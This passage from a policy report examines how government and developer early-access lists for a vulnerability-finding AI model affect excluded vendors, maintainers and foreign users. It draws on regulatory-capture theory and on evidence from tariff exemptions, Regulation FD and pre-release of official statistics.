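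Some vendors waited because officials objected. Around the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to admit about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reported reason was a shortage of computing power, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If Anthropic admitted those companies in its June expansion, the dispute may have delayed them by about a month. In the illustration, a month with only the rival listed would cost a vendor about $3.8 million in sales.

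Independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and sell their findings through bug bounty programmes, did not get the model either. Mosk followed about 7,200 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on members' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it, although part of this decline may have begun before the launch. The same researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Unlisted vendors gained some expert attention because members needed less of it. The study does not measure the effect on the researchers' income.

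Anthropic scans open-source maintainers' code for them, so they get the findings without the model, but they lack time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings after nearly five months, of which fewer than 10 per cent had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's ledger recorded 202 as fixed, or 0.8 per cent. The count has problems, since Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells competing information about vulnerabilities. Even 421 fixes would be under 2 per cent of the findings.

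Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who received five findings from Mythos and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Giving every maintainer early access would let them run their own searches but would not give them more time to fix what they found. Money for reviewers would probably help more, but Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups is small next to the $100 million in usage credits.

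Local utilities, hospitals and community banks lose protection more than money, because few of them compete with anyone on the list. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. There seem to be no published estimates of how much the two-month wait until the June expansion harmed them.

Foreign companies can lose access suddenly for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the export controls of 12 June shut out security staff at international partners and even foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a selected group of organisations, all of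 them American. By early July, Anthropic was working with officials to include international partners again.

A European security vendor in this position would lose sales to American rivals, as the unlisted vendor does in the illustration, and would find it harder to promise customers a service built on an American model. Allied governments lose the chance to test a model before it affects their own banks and power grids. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis. The G7 talks about a "trusted partners" scheme might restore access for some allies, but most of the world would still be left out.

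Chinese and Russian companies were deliberately excluded at every stage, which many Americans would count as a benefit of the list. But the exclusion also puts people outside China at risk, because people in many countries use Chinese routers, cameras and computers. Mosk found that most of the flaws attackers exploited in Chinese products were in devices such as routers and cameras, which criminals use on a large scale in networks of infected machines. Unrepaired flaws in these devices can therefore also harm people who never bought one.

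### When members' fixes protect everyone else

Supporters of restricted access have a good reply to many of these complaints. Outsiders use the same software as everyone else, so when Microsoft repairs Windows or Mozilla repairs Firefox, a rural hospital gets the same patch as a Wall Street bank. Mosk found that this worked well for Linux. The security teams of four major versions had no access to Mythos but passed on fixes for members' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day.

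This helps an outsider only if a member maintains or scans the software the outsider uses, the maintainer finishes the repair, and the outsider installs it. Members often don't maintain or scan specialised software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that AI models do best on code similar to what they trained on, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. Mythos is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, which hospitals, utilities and small banks depend on. Early access for the makers of these systems would help only if they had engineers who could make up for the model's unfamiliarity with the code.

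Installing a fix is often the slowest step. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but a device is safe only once it receives the new version. Until then its owner may be worse off than before, because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Mosk found that the number of members' flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. The number that attackers actually used did not rise noticeably, though the data cannot rule out an increase smaller than a doubling.

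Foreign users have another reason for doubt. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that the order does not require Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, to make those flaws public. The German outlet concludes that the NSA and other agencies could decide whether a flaw gets fixed, when, and by whom. The NSA also conducts cyber operations against foreign targets, so an allied government might reasonably worry that the agency would keep a useful flaw secret. There is no public evidence that the clearinghouse has done this.

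Shared fixes also don't prevent lost sales. A security vendor without early access is safer when Microsoft patches Windows, but it still has to compete for contracts against rivals that have the better tool.

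## How could a safety list be captured, and how would one tell?

If a place on an early-access list can bring in millions of dollars in sales, companies have a reason to influence who gets one, and officials have something to trade. Economists and lawyers have described several ways this kind of capture happens in other fields. Capture is hard to detect from the membership alone, because a fairly chosen list would probably include the largest software companies too.

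### Members who want a short list

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Most later work on capture starts from this article, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

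Of Stigler's arguments, the one about market entry best fits an early-access list. He asked why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas when the government could have paid them instead. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners equally well. He answered that the refiners would have had to share the cash with every company that later started refining oil. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. In trucking, for example, more than 5,000 companies a year were applying for federal licences while the number of licensed carriers kept falling.

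A member of an early-access list is in a similar position. Anthropic's usage credits, like the cash, give a member no lead over its competitors if they get them too. A member that wanted an advantage would do better to ask for conditions its rivals could not meet, such as a minimum number of customers, an expensive security certificate or staff with government clearances. It could defend any of these on safety grounds, and it might be right. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's later view that rules can be good for safety on balance and still favour large companies. Established drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine works far more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell.

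Stigler also expected politics to help small companies in some ways. When the government distributed oil quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Officials cannot divide a place on a safety list in this way, but similar pressure might lead them to admit a few small vendors.

He also expected industries to seek power over substitutes, as butter producers did over margarine. Open models are a substitute for closed ones. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had shaped the government's framework to suit themselves, it would probably burden open models at least as much as their own. By several accounts it exempts open models, which is some evidence against capture by these three developers. Nvidia, which favours open models, had more reason to want the exemption, but the August meetings its staff attended were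 about a finished document.

### What rivals would spend on one place

Competition for a place can waste money even if nobody does anything improper. The standard model of this comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose that n equal rivals want a prize worth V, and that each one's chance of winning is its share of everything they spend on lobbying. If a company spends x and total spending is X, it wins with probability x/X, and its expected profit is Vx/X − x. It will keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to the expected prize, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Because the rivals are equal, X = nx, and each of them spends:

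x = (n − 1)V / n²

In the earlier illustration, a vendor could expect $13.8 million more in contracts if it got an eight-week head start than if its rival did. If two vendors compete for one place, each spends a quarter of that, about $3.5 million, on lobbying. Their spending cancels out, so each still has a 50 per cent chance. Both are worse off on average than if there were no list, because one vendor gains only the sales that the other loses, and both have paid for lobbying. Ten rivals for the same prize would spend about $1.2 million each, or $12.4 million in total, which is 90 per cent of its value.

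These figures are too high for a real vendor, because the $13.8 million is revenue. A vendor that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would value the prize at about $2.8 million and spend about $700,000. The model also assumes that lobbying works. If officials ranked applicants by how many people depended on their software, and published the ranking, vendors would have little reason to hire lobbyists. They might instead hire engineers to fix flaws faster, which would be useful.

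### Officials who charge for access

McChesney (2002), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* that many companies pay politicians to leave them alone. McChesney's example is a proposed tax of a dollar on every six-pack of beer. Brewers would pay up to what the tax would cost them to stop it, and the money would go to campaign funds instead of the Treasury. Politicians call such bills "juice bills" or, in Illinois, "fetcher bills". When Congressman Jim Leach proposed a bill in 1987 to reduce speculation in financial futures, an Illinois colleague told him it was shaping up as a fetcher, whatever Leach had intended.

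Licences create the same opportunity. McChesney mentions Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana who had recently been convicted of taking payments for riverboat casino licences.

With an early-access list, officials could ask a company for something in return for approval, or threaten to delay a developer's next model. McChesney expected that if the law limited donations, companies would instead offer other things, such as political endorsements or silence about a bill they would normally oppose. A developer might drop a lawsuit or stop criticising a policy, and this would not appear in any register of donations.

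Politicians are unlikely to demand such payments from rural hospitals. McChesney explains that politicians cannot collect 25 cents each from 285 million people who want to avoid a one-dollar tax, because organising the payments would cost more than they raised. A few rich developers and security vendors are much easier to approach.

McChesney's argument also makes donations harder to interpret. If a company gives money to the governing party and then gets onto the list, it may have bought a favour, paid to avoid a penalty or donated for some unrelated reason. McChesney was writing against limits on campaign money, so it suited him to treat payments as defensive, and much of his evidence is newspaper anecdotes. But a company that pays to be left alone gains nothing visible, so an investigator who looks only for winners will miss such payments.

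The June export controls on Anthropic's models look a little like extraction, since the government was already fighting the company in court. But the official reason for easing them was Anthropic's progress on the government's concerns, which an honest regulator would also have wanted. Calling this extraction would require evidence that officials asked for something else.

### Capture in good faith

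Officials can also favour an industry while trying to do their job properly. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes several ways this can happen. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who warned that an agency may rely on facts from the companies it regulates and be unable to check them. He also cites Wendy Wagner, who described a more deliberate version in which interest groups flood an agency with complicated material that the law obliges it to consider.

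The government is less vulnerable to capture when it decides which models to cover, because the NSA can test a model itself. It depends more on companies when it chooses partners, because the developer knows what kinds of flaw its model is good at finding and each vendor knows how many customers run its software. If officials had no other source, they would probably accept most of the developer's draft list and defend it with the companies' own figures. They would have no way of knowing whether the list was good.

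Researchers were worried about industry influence on AI policy before these lists existed. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how companies exert that influence. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, nine their management of information, and seven the effect of their status on officials. These counts reflect what the experts believed and don't measure how often each kind of influence occurred. The experts were mainly worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. With an early-access list, companies might instead want strict conditions if those conditions kept out competitors.

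Kwak writes mainly about what he calls cultural capture, in which officials may come to share an industry's view because they identify with its people, look up to them or belong to the same social circles. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials were often dealing with people much like themselves. In one of his anecdotes, a regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the regulator for a member of the government's new consumer protection team.

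Kwak supports this with experiments on group loyalty and status. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned them at random. In another study, people offered more money to players labelled as "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random too. These experiments show that such biases exist, but not that they decided any regulation. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that the theory is hard to prove, because a regulatory decision always has more than one possible explanation.

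Suppose an official has a month to name ten reliable security companies. Most people would start with companies whose staff they had worked with and found competent. This can happen without any lobbying, and an equally good vendor may be left out because the official has never heard of it. An outsider with the full list could look for companies whose staff shared a former employer with the officials who chose them, and ask whether the importance of those companies' software was enough to explain their selection.

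### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people are too quick to conclude that capture has occurred. Their historical example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railways could use it. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen, although scholars have often cited it as proof that the railways captured the commission.

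They also object to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. An early-access list will always produce winners too, even if it is drawn up honestly.

Carpenter and Moss instead ask for three kinds of evidence:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong
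- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift

Suppose officials say that the list should protect as many people as possible, and they have one place left and two applicants. Vendor A protects 40 million people and vendor B protects 35 million, so they choose A. Their stated aim explains why they favoured the larger company.

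Now suppose B protects 45 million people, and officials reject it under a new condition that members must have held federal contracts for ten years. The condition has little to do with repairing software, so the policy has moved away from its aim. If emails show that A proposed the condition to keep B out, there is a good case that A captured the list. If an official copied it from an old procurement form, the rejection is still unfair to B, but A did not capture the list.

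| What an outsider might notice | Innocent explanation | Evidence of something worse |
|---|---|---|
| Most members are very large companies | They maintain the software most people use | Officials refused smaller companies whose software was just as important |
| A new condition excludes a member's rival | A leak showed that the condition was necessary | The member asked for the condition |
| Officials accept the developer's whole draft list | It was a good draft | They had no independent way to check it |
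| A critic of the government loses access | Its security was poor | Companies with the same faults kept their access |

By this test, the large companies on Anthropic's first list are not evidence of capture. Anthropic chose that list itself, so if it favoured its customers, that might have been unfair, but it would not be capture of a public decision.

The test also has gaps. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may miss some real capture. It would miss most cases in which officials simply trusted people they knew. Their definition concerns what industry does to government, so it does not cover an official who excludes a company for criticising the president. Finding that kind of abuse requires comparing how officials treated friends and opponents.

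Someone who proves capture still has to work out how much harm it did. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong when it would be better to abolish or completely replace the policy. If a member kept one deserving rival off a list that still got Windows and Firefox repaired early, the capture would be weak, and admitting the rival would make more sense than abolishing the list.

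### Donations and tariff exemptions

The closest numerical evidence on political favouritism comes from tariffs. From 2018, the first Trump administration imposed tariffs that eventually covered about $550 billion a year of Chinese imports. Companies could apply for exemptions, one product at a time. The Office of the US Trade Representative alone decided, and said it would consider the harm to American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. As in the selection of trusted partners, officials granted something valuable case by case, for reasons of national interest.

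Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether politics affected which applications the trade office approved. They started with 52,747 applications and kept the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete data. The office had approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6 per cent.

The researchers collected each company's lobbying expenses and the donations made through its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and gives it to candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, well before the tariffs, so companies could not have been donating to win exemptions. They then compared applications using a probit regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and accounted for the official criteria and for each company's size, industry and finances. In this table, "much higher" means higher by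 one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely companies differ.

| Feature of the application | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Much higher donations to Republicans | Up 3.94 percentage points |
| Much higher donations to Democrats | Down 3.40 points |
| Much higher lobbying expenses | Up 2.15 points |
| Substitutes available outside China | Down 3.3 points |
| Product strategically important to China | Down 67.3 points |

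The official criteria clearly mattered, since the trade office almost never exempted a product that was strategically important to China. But donations to either party mattered about as much as whether the company could buy the product elsewhere. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending there would have been 928 approvals instead of 1,022. The difference of 94 is the approvals gained through political spending minus those lost through it, so the spending probably affected more than 94 decisions.

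Lobbying may have helped because companies that lobby explain their needs better, which would be fairly harmless. The result for Democratic donations is much harder to explain this way, since giving money to the other party does not make an application less informative. The researchers concluded that the administration was rewarding supporters and punishing opponents. They checked whether it was instead protecting Republican states, certain industries or companies with many employees. The donation results held up, but the effect of lobbying was no longer statistically significant in several of these checks.

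Investors seem to have expected the favouritism. A company's shares typically rose by about half a per cent around an approval, worth about $51 million to the median company. Among companies that had donated, those that favoured Republicans less than most gained about 2.2 per cent. The more Republican-leaning donors gained nothing, presumably because investors had already assumed they would win approval. This comparison covers only 254 approvals.

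The researchers also looked at exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department, which handled these, published the applications and invited comments, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Among 14,671 requests from publicly traded companies, political spending made no difference to the chance of approval. Fotak and colleagues attribute this to better oversight and transparency. They may be right, but companies also had less reason to compete for favours, because the department approved almost 89 per cent of these requests.

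The result does not show that the steel process was clean, either. In October 2019 the Commerce Department's inspector general issued an alert about signs of improper influence, including officials' off-the-record contacts with interested companies. A study of donations cannot detect such contacts, which is a reason to record who spoke to officials about an early-access list as well as who gave money to politicians.

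The study is observational and covers one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers said they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions handled under President Biden. Covering one administration matters less for the AI list than it might elsewhere, because the president who signed Executive Order 14409 also led the administration they studied. A tariff exemption was also a less precise reward than early access, because it applied to every company that imported the product, while a government can admit a friendly company to an early-access list without admitting its competitors.

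### A fast lane for medicines

In June 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced national priority vouchers, which offer a company a decision on a medicine in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The FDA said it would favour products that served national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis, bringing manufacturing to the United States or making medicines more affordable.

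In November 2025, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for obesity drugs in the same week that they agreed with President Trump to lower their prices. The awards can reasonably be defended, because cheaper medicines benefit the public and affordability was one of the criteria. But criteria this broad make it hard to tell whether a company earned its voucher or bargained for it.

The AI order's aim of promoting "secure innovation" is just as broad. Officials could admit a company that had promised to build a factory or cut its prices, and say that the company met this aim. To tell a security decision from a bargain, an outsider would need to know what else the company and the government were discussing at the time.

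### Is there evidence of favouritism in the AI list?

The best-known accusations are hypothetical. Besides its example of a list that admits one political party and excludes the other, the Center for American Progress suggests that a president could hold back one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. It also suggests that officials could secretly demand political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. Such demands would be a form of rent extraction in which officials obtain compliance instead of money.

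The think tank is a determined critic of the administration, so it would presumably have cited a real case of a manipulated list if it had known of one. It does cite conflicts, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and an executive order against "woke AI". These make it easier to believe that officials would punish a developer, but they are not evidence about how anyone chose the companies on a list.

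There is better evidence that officials treated developers unequally when they previewed the framework in August, since smaller and open-source developers mostly missed the preview. But this does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because officials may have invited the companies whose models they expected to review, and there is no public sign that those companies asked them to exclude anyone else.

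The White House's earlier objection to expanding Anthropic's list also has several possible explanations. Existing members would have gained from a delay, as Stigler would expect, but no public evidence shows that any of them asked for it. Officials might have been worried about leaks or wanted to put pressure on Anthropic.

Researchers can't yet repeat the tariff study for early access. The trade office published its applications and decisions, but nobody has published a list of companies that were refused early access. A list of members would help, but researchers also need the refusals to tell whether party donors did better than other applicants.

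Even with complete records, there might be too few companies to detect favouritism statistically unless it was blatant. If about 15 per cent of applicants succeeded, a researcher would need more than a thousand donors and a similar number of non-donors to detect a four-point difference in success rates reliably. Anthropic's list had about 200 members in June. Evidence of subtler favouritism would have to come from emails, records of meetings or a witness.

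The Next Web reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it. If it wins, outsiders could see whether the framework contains any criteria for trusted partners, but they still would not know which companies had applied or why officials had rejected any of them.

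## What do the rules on selective disclosure in securities markets show?

Financial markets are easier to study than early-access lists. Exchanges record prices to the second, so researchers can see how much early information was worth and what changed when a privileged group lost it. Since 2000, American regulators have restricted selective disclosure, the practice of giving valuable information to some market participants before others. Their main rule seems to have made personal connections less profitable, though it may also have hurt small companies. The rule would not stop a developer from giving a model to one company before another, but other laws already bar list members and officials from trading on what they know.

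### Why regulators acted

In the late 1990s, many American companies told favoured analysts and large investors about their earnings before they told the public. An investor who heard early that profits would be poor could sell shares to somebody who had not heard. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, thought this had essentially the same economic effects as insider trading, but the law on it was much less clear. When the SEC announced a new rule on the practice in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), it objected that people were profiting from their access to executives instead of from skill or hard work.

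They were also worried that executives could use information to buy goodwill. Companies had reportedly shut analysts out of calls and meetings after the analysts published negative views, which gave others a reason to write favourably. Early access to a model creates a similar temptation. Security companies on an early-access list also test AI models and comment on them in public, and a company that depends on a developer for access might soften a critical report. If officials control the list, a company might be just as careful about criticising the government.

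The SEC received nearly 6,000 comment letters, most of them from individual investors who wanted the rule. Some industry groups argued that the evidence of selective disclosure was anecdotal and that companies were already improving voluntarily. The SEC conceded that it could not measure selective disclosure, because people hide it. But it noted that all the cases in the press reports it cited happened after it began complaining publicly about the practice, and some happened after it proposed the rule. It therefore doubted that voluntary improvement would be enough.

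### How Regulation FD works

Regulation FD (for "Fair Disclosure") took effect on 23 October 2000. It applies to issuers, in practice companies with publicly traded shares or bonds. If an issuer gives material, nonpublic information about itself to certain people, it must give it to everyone.

Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding whether to invest. Companies asked the SEC for a fixed list of material information, but it refused because any list would include too much or too little. It instead named some subjects that companies should check carefully, including new products and the gain or loss of a contract.

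Regulation FD covers disclosures by senior officials and by staff who regularly talk to investors or market professionals. If an engineer leaks a secret against the company's instructions, the company has not broken the rule, although the engineer may have broken other laws.

The rule covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers and managers, investment funds, and shareholders who seem likely to trade on the information. The SEC's first draft covered disclosures to anyone outside the company. Businesses objected that this would interfere with ordinary conversations with customers, suppliers, partners and government regulators, and the SEC narrowed the rule. A company can therefore show a customer an unreleased product without telling the public.

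The deadline for publication depends on whether the disclosure was intentional. Suppose a finance director tells a fund manager over dinner that the company has lost its biggest client. If the director knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the news was material and not yet public, the company had to publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was a slip, the company has 24 hours from when a senior official realises what happened, or until the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. A company that discovers a slip on Friday evening therefore has until trading opens on Monday morning.

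The current rule, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, still exempts disclosures to recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. It also exempts disclosures to lawyers, bankers and accountants who already owe the company a duty of trust. The SEC reasoned that companies sometimes need to share secrets for legitimate business reasons, and that insider-trading law would apply to any of these people who traded on them. A promise of secrecy therefore lets the company share information without breaking the rule, while the recipient becomes liable for trading on it. The 2000 version also exempted credit-rating agencies, but the SEC removed that exemption in 2010, so an agency now has to rely on a promise or a duty of confidence.

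Only the SEC can enforce the rule, since a breach does not by itself give investors a right to sue.

### Did the rule work?

Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The effectiveness of Regulation FD*, compared how far share prices moved when analysts published earnings forecasts and recommendations in the year before the rule and the year after. If analysts had been passing on private information from companies, their reports should have become less valuable once they stopped receiving it. Prices moved 28 per cent less after the rule. Technology shares were collapsing during the same two years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. But the reduction in price movements also varied with characteristics of brokerage firms and shares that were related to earlier selective disclosure, and a general market slump would not obviously produce that pattern.

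The best evidence on personal connections comes from *Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010), which identified analysts with an educational link to a senior officer of a company they covered. Before the rule, these analysts' recommendations on such companies earned 9.36 per cent a year more than their recommendations on companies where they had no link. After the rule, the difference was almost zero. In Britain, where the law on selective disclosure did not change, the difference stayed large throughout. This makes it less likely that something else, such as the end of the technology boom, removed the advantage in America.

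This is relevant to officials who choose vendors from people they already know. The American analysts may not have thought they were corrupt, and the executives may simply have talked more freely to someone from the same university. The analysts' advantage was still worth a great deal of money, and a disclosure rule removed it without anyone having to prove bad intent.

The rule's effect also seems to have depended on enforcement. In 2005 the SEC lost its first court case under Regulation FD, against the software company Siebel Systems. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts' reports became more informative after the decision, especially when the analysts had observable private contact with managers. The rule's text had not changed, but managers apparently feared it less. No agency has a comparable power to bring a case over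 unequal early access to AI models.

The rule may have made it more expensive for small companies to raise money. *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, information, and the cost of capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2007) found that analysts shifted their attention after the rule and that other ways of communicating did not make up for the loss. Small companies' cost of capital, the return investors demand for putting money into them, rose. The study used quarterly data from 1997 to 2002 on companies listed in New York and on Nasdaq, divided by size, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *SEC Regulation FD Raises the Cost of Capital for Small Firms*. The small companies were very small, with an average market value of $71 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*. The stock market boom and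 crash happened in the same years, so the rule may not be responsible for all of the increase.

One plausible explanation is that small companies had used private information to get analysts to pay attention to them at all. Something similar could happen if a government required developers to give all direct competitors early access at the same time. A developer can vet four large operating-system makers in a week or two, but vetting 300 small suppliers of hospital software would take much longer, so the developer might not give any of those suppliers access until general release.

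### Early sight of official statistics in Britain

British ministers, their advisers and other officials used to receive important economic statistics 24 hours before the public. The government said ministers needed the time to prepare their comments. This practice resembles an early-access list more than Regulation FD does, because the government chose the recipients and gave an official reason for the delay.

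The number of people with early access to the figures for gross domestic product grew from 10 or 11 between 2006 and 2009 to 20 in 2010, 39 in 2011 and around 50 from 2015 to 2017, although the code of practice called for strict limits. A newspaper counted more than 100 people with early access to some statistics. The UK Statistics Authority recommended a change in 2010, but the Office for National Statistics did not end early access until 1 July 2017. The Bank of England followed three weeks later.

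Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, tested whether anyone had been trading on the figures. They used prices for futures contracts on the pound against the dollar from 2012 to 2019, and measured how surprising each announcement was:

surprise = (published figure − median forecast) / standard deviation of that gap

Before the release of three of the four official statistics that affected the pound, its price consistently moved in the direction the figures would later push it. This should not happen if nobody knows the figures in advance. The movement became statistically clear about 30 minutes before publication and made up, on average, 42 per cent of the total change in price.

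When retail sales were one standard deviation better than expected, for example, the pound typically rose by about 0.22 per cent in all, with about 0.10 percentage points of that rise coming before the release. Someone who bought $10 million worth of pounds early could have made about $22,000 before costs, while a trader who waited for the announcement could have made at most about $12,000.

After July 2017, the currency market's movement ahead of official statistics fell by about 94 per cent, and its reaction at the moment of release grew by 32 per cent. Before the change, the market had not moved ahead of two private business surveys that officials never received in advance. Afterwards, its reaction to those surveys weakened, as did its reaction to American statistics. A general change in the currency market therefore doesn't explain the result, and Kurov and colleagues found no sign that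 the Brexit vote did either.

The study does not prove that an official leaked anything. Traders can also forecast statistics from satellite images or by analysing public information better than their rivals, but there is no obvious reason why these methods would have stopped working when ministers lost their early copies. Sancetta, one of the researchers, also had a stake in the outcome. A university's submission to the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's assessment of academic research, credits Sancetta's earlier work and the press reports based on it with helping to end ministers' early access. That is a reason for another team to repeat the study, though the data came from an exchange and the researchers could not have influenced the prices.

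Britain kept an exception for people who need a statistic early "to act or make a decision in the public interest". For instance, Bank of England staff have seen inflation figures early when they were due out shortly before a decision on interest rates. This exception is a useful model for a safety list because it depends on what a person has to do, not on rank. On this basis, an engineer repairing a hospital's software would qualify for early access to an AI model, but sales staff at the engineer's company would not.

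Journalists could still read some figures early in a locked briefing room, but could not send anything out before the official time. Such rooms need close supervision. At the US Department of Labor, one person used a phone during a lock-in, and news organisations had installed their own equipment, which the department's staff could not check. The department ended its lock-ins in 2020.

### A two-second lead for sale

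The University of Michigan surveys American households about the economy, and its index of consumer sentiment can move share prices. From 2007, the news and data company Thomson Reuters had exclusive rights to distribute the index. It released the figures at 9:55, but sent them to some high-speed traders two seconds earlier. The New York Times reported that around a dozen clients each paid more than $6,000 a month for this early access, which comes to roughly $860,000 a year in total. Thomson Reuters suspended the arrangement in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general.

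In *Early peek advantage?* (2017), Hu, Pan and Wang examined trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index at those moments. Traders exchanged 2,855 contracts in the first second of the early release, compared with about 87 a second on ordinary days. On bad-news days the price fell by about 0.10 per cent in that first second, and almost nine tenths of the fall came within the first 200 milliseconds. The price had finished adjusting by 9:55, when everyone else received the figure.

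Hu and colleagues concluded that other investors lost little, because the fast traders had mostly traded with one another. The early release also seemed to help prices settle. After a similar business survey that everyone received at once, prices kept moving for another four seconds. Prices showed no such delay with the Michigan index until Thomson Reuters ended the early release. Hu and colleagues criticised rules such as Regulation FD for relying more on simple ideas of fairness than on economic analysis.

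Their conclusion depends on ordinary investors knowing about the early release and not trading in those two seconds. Thomson Reuters advertised the service to high-speed traders, but the arrangement became widely known only through press reports in June 2013. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, looked at individual shares on Nasdaq instead of index futures and found that traders who bought or sold aggressively during the two seconds made substantial profits. Those on the other side of the trades may have been other fast traders, but they may also have been slower investors whose old orders were still in the market.

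The Michigan case was probably less harmful than the British one because a dozen rivals got the figures at the same moment and raced to use them. In Britain, any trader with the figures had no need to hurry and could wait until the market was busy enough to hide their trades. How long early access lasts may therefore matter less than how many competitors share it and whether everyone else knows about it. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 unnamed customers in June, those customers' competitors could not tell whether they were bidding against a company that had the model.

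### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulation FD binds companies, not governments, so it does not apply to the White House's decision to preview its framework for invited developers in August. Google's parent, Alphabet, has to comply because it is a listed company, but a developer with no publicly traded securities generally does not. The rule does not stop even a listed developer from giving a model to most list members, since they are its customers or partners.

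| What happens | Does Regulation FD require publication? |
|---|---|
| Google gives an unreleased model to a security vendor for testing | No, because a vendor acting as a customer is not a covered recipient |
| Google gives it to a bank that owns a brokerage, under a confidentiality agreement | No, because of the agreement |
| Google's finance chief tells a hedge fund when the model will launch, with no promise of secrecy | Yes, if the date is material to Alphabet's investors |
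| A listed vendor tells one analyst that it has joined an early-access list | Yes, if joining is material to the vendor's investors |
| An official tells a vendor that its rival will get access on Friday | No, because the rule does not apply to governments |

A model is a tool as well as news. The value of news falls once the price has adjusted to it, which took a fifth of a second in the Michigan case, but a list member can keep using the model throughout its head start. Publishing everything known about the model would not help a competitor much, because the competitor still could not run it.

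The most serious difference is that Regulation FD's remedy for unequal disclosure, requiring disclosure to everybody at once, would abolish an early-access list. Such a list protects the public only because access is unequal.

But much of a company's advantage comes from news about the access list rather than from the model itself. Officials and developers could restrict the model and still announce release dates, admission conditions and the next round of applications to everyone at once. A vendor left out of a two-week preview could then at least tell its customers when it expected to catch up. Announcing a date might help attackers prepare, though they would learn of the release soon anyway.

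### Trading on a release date

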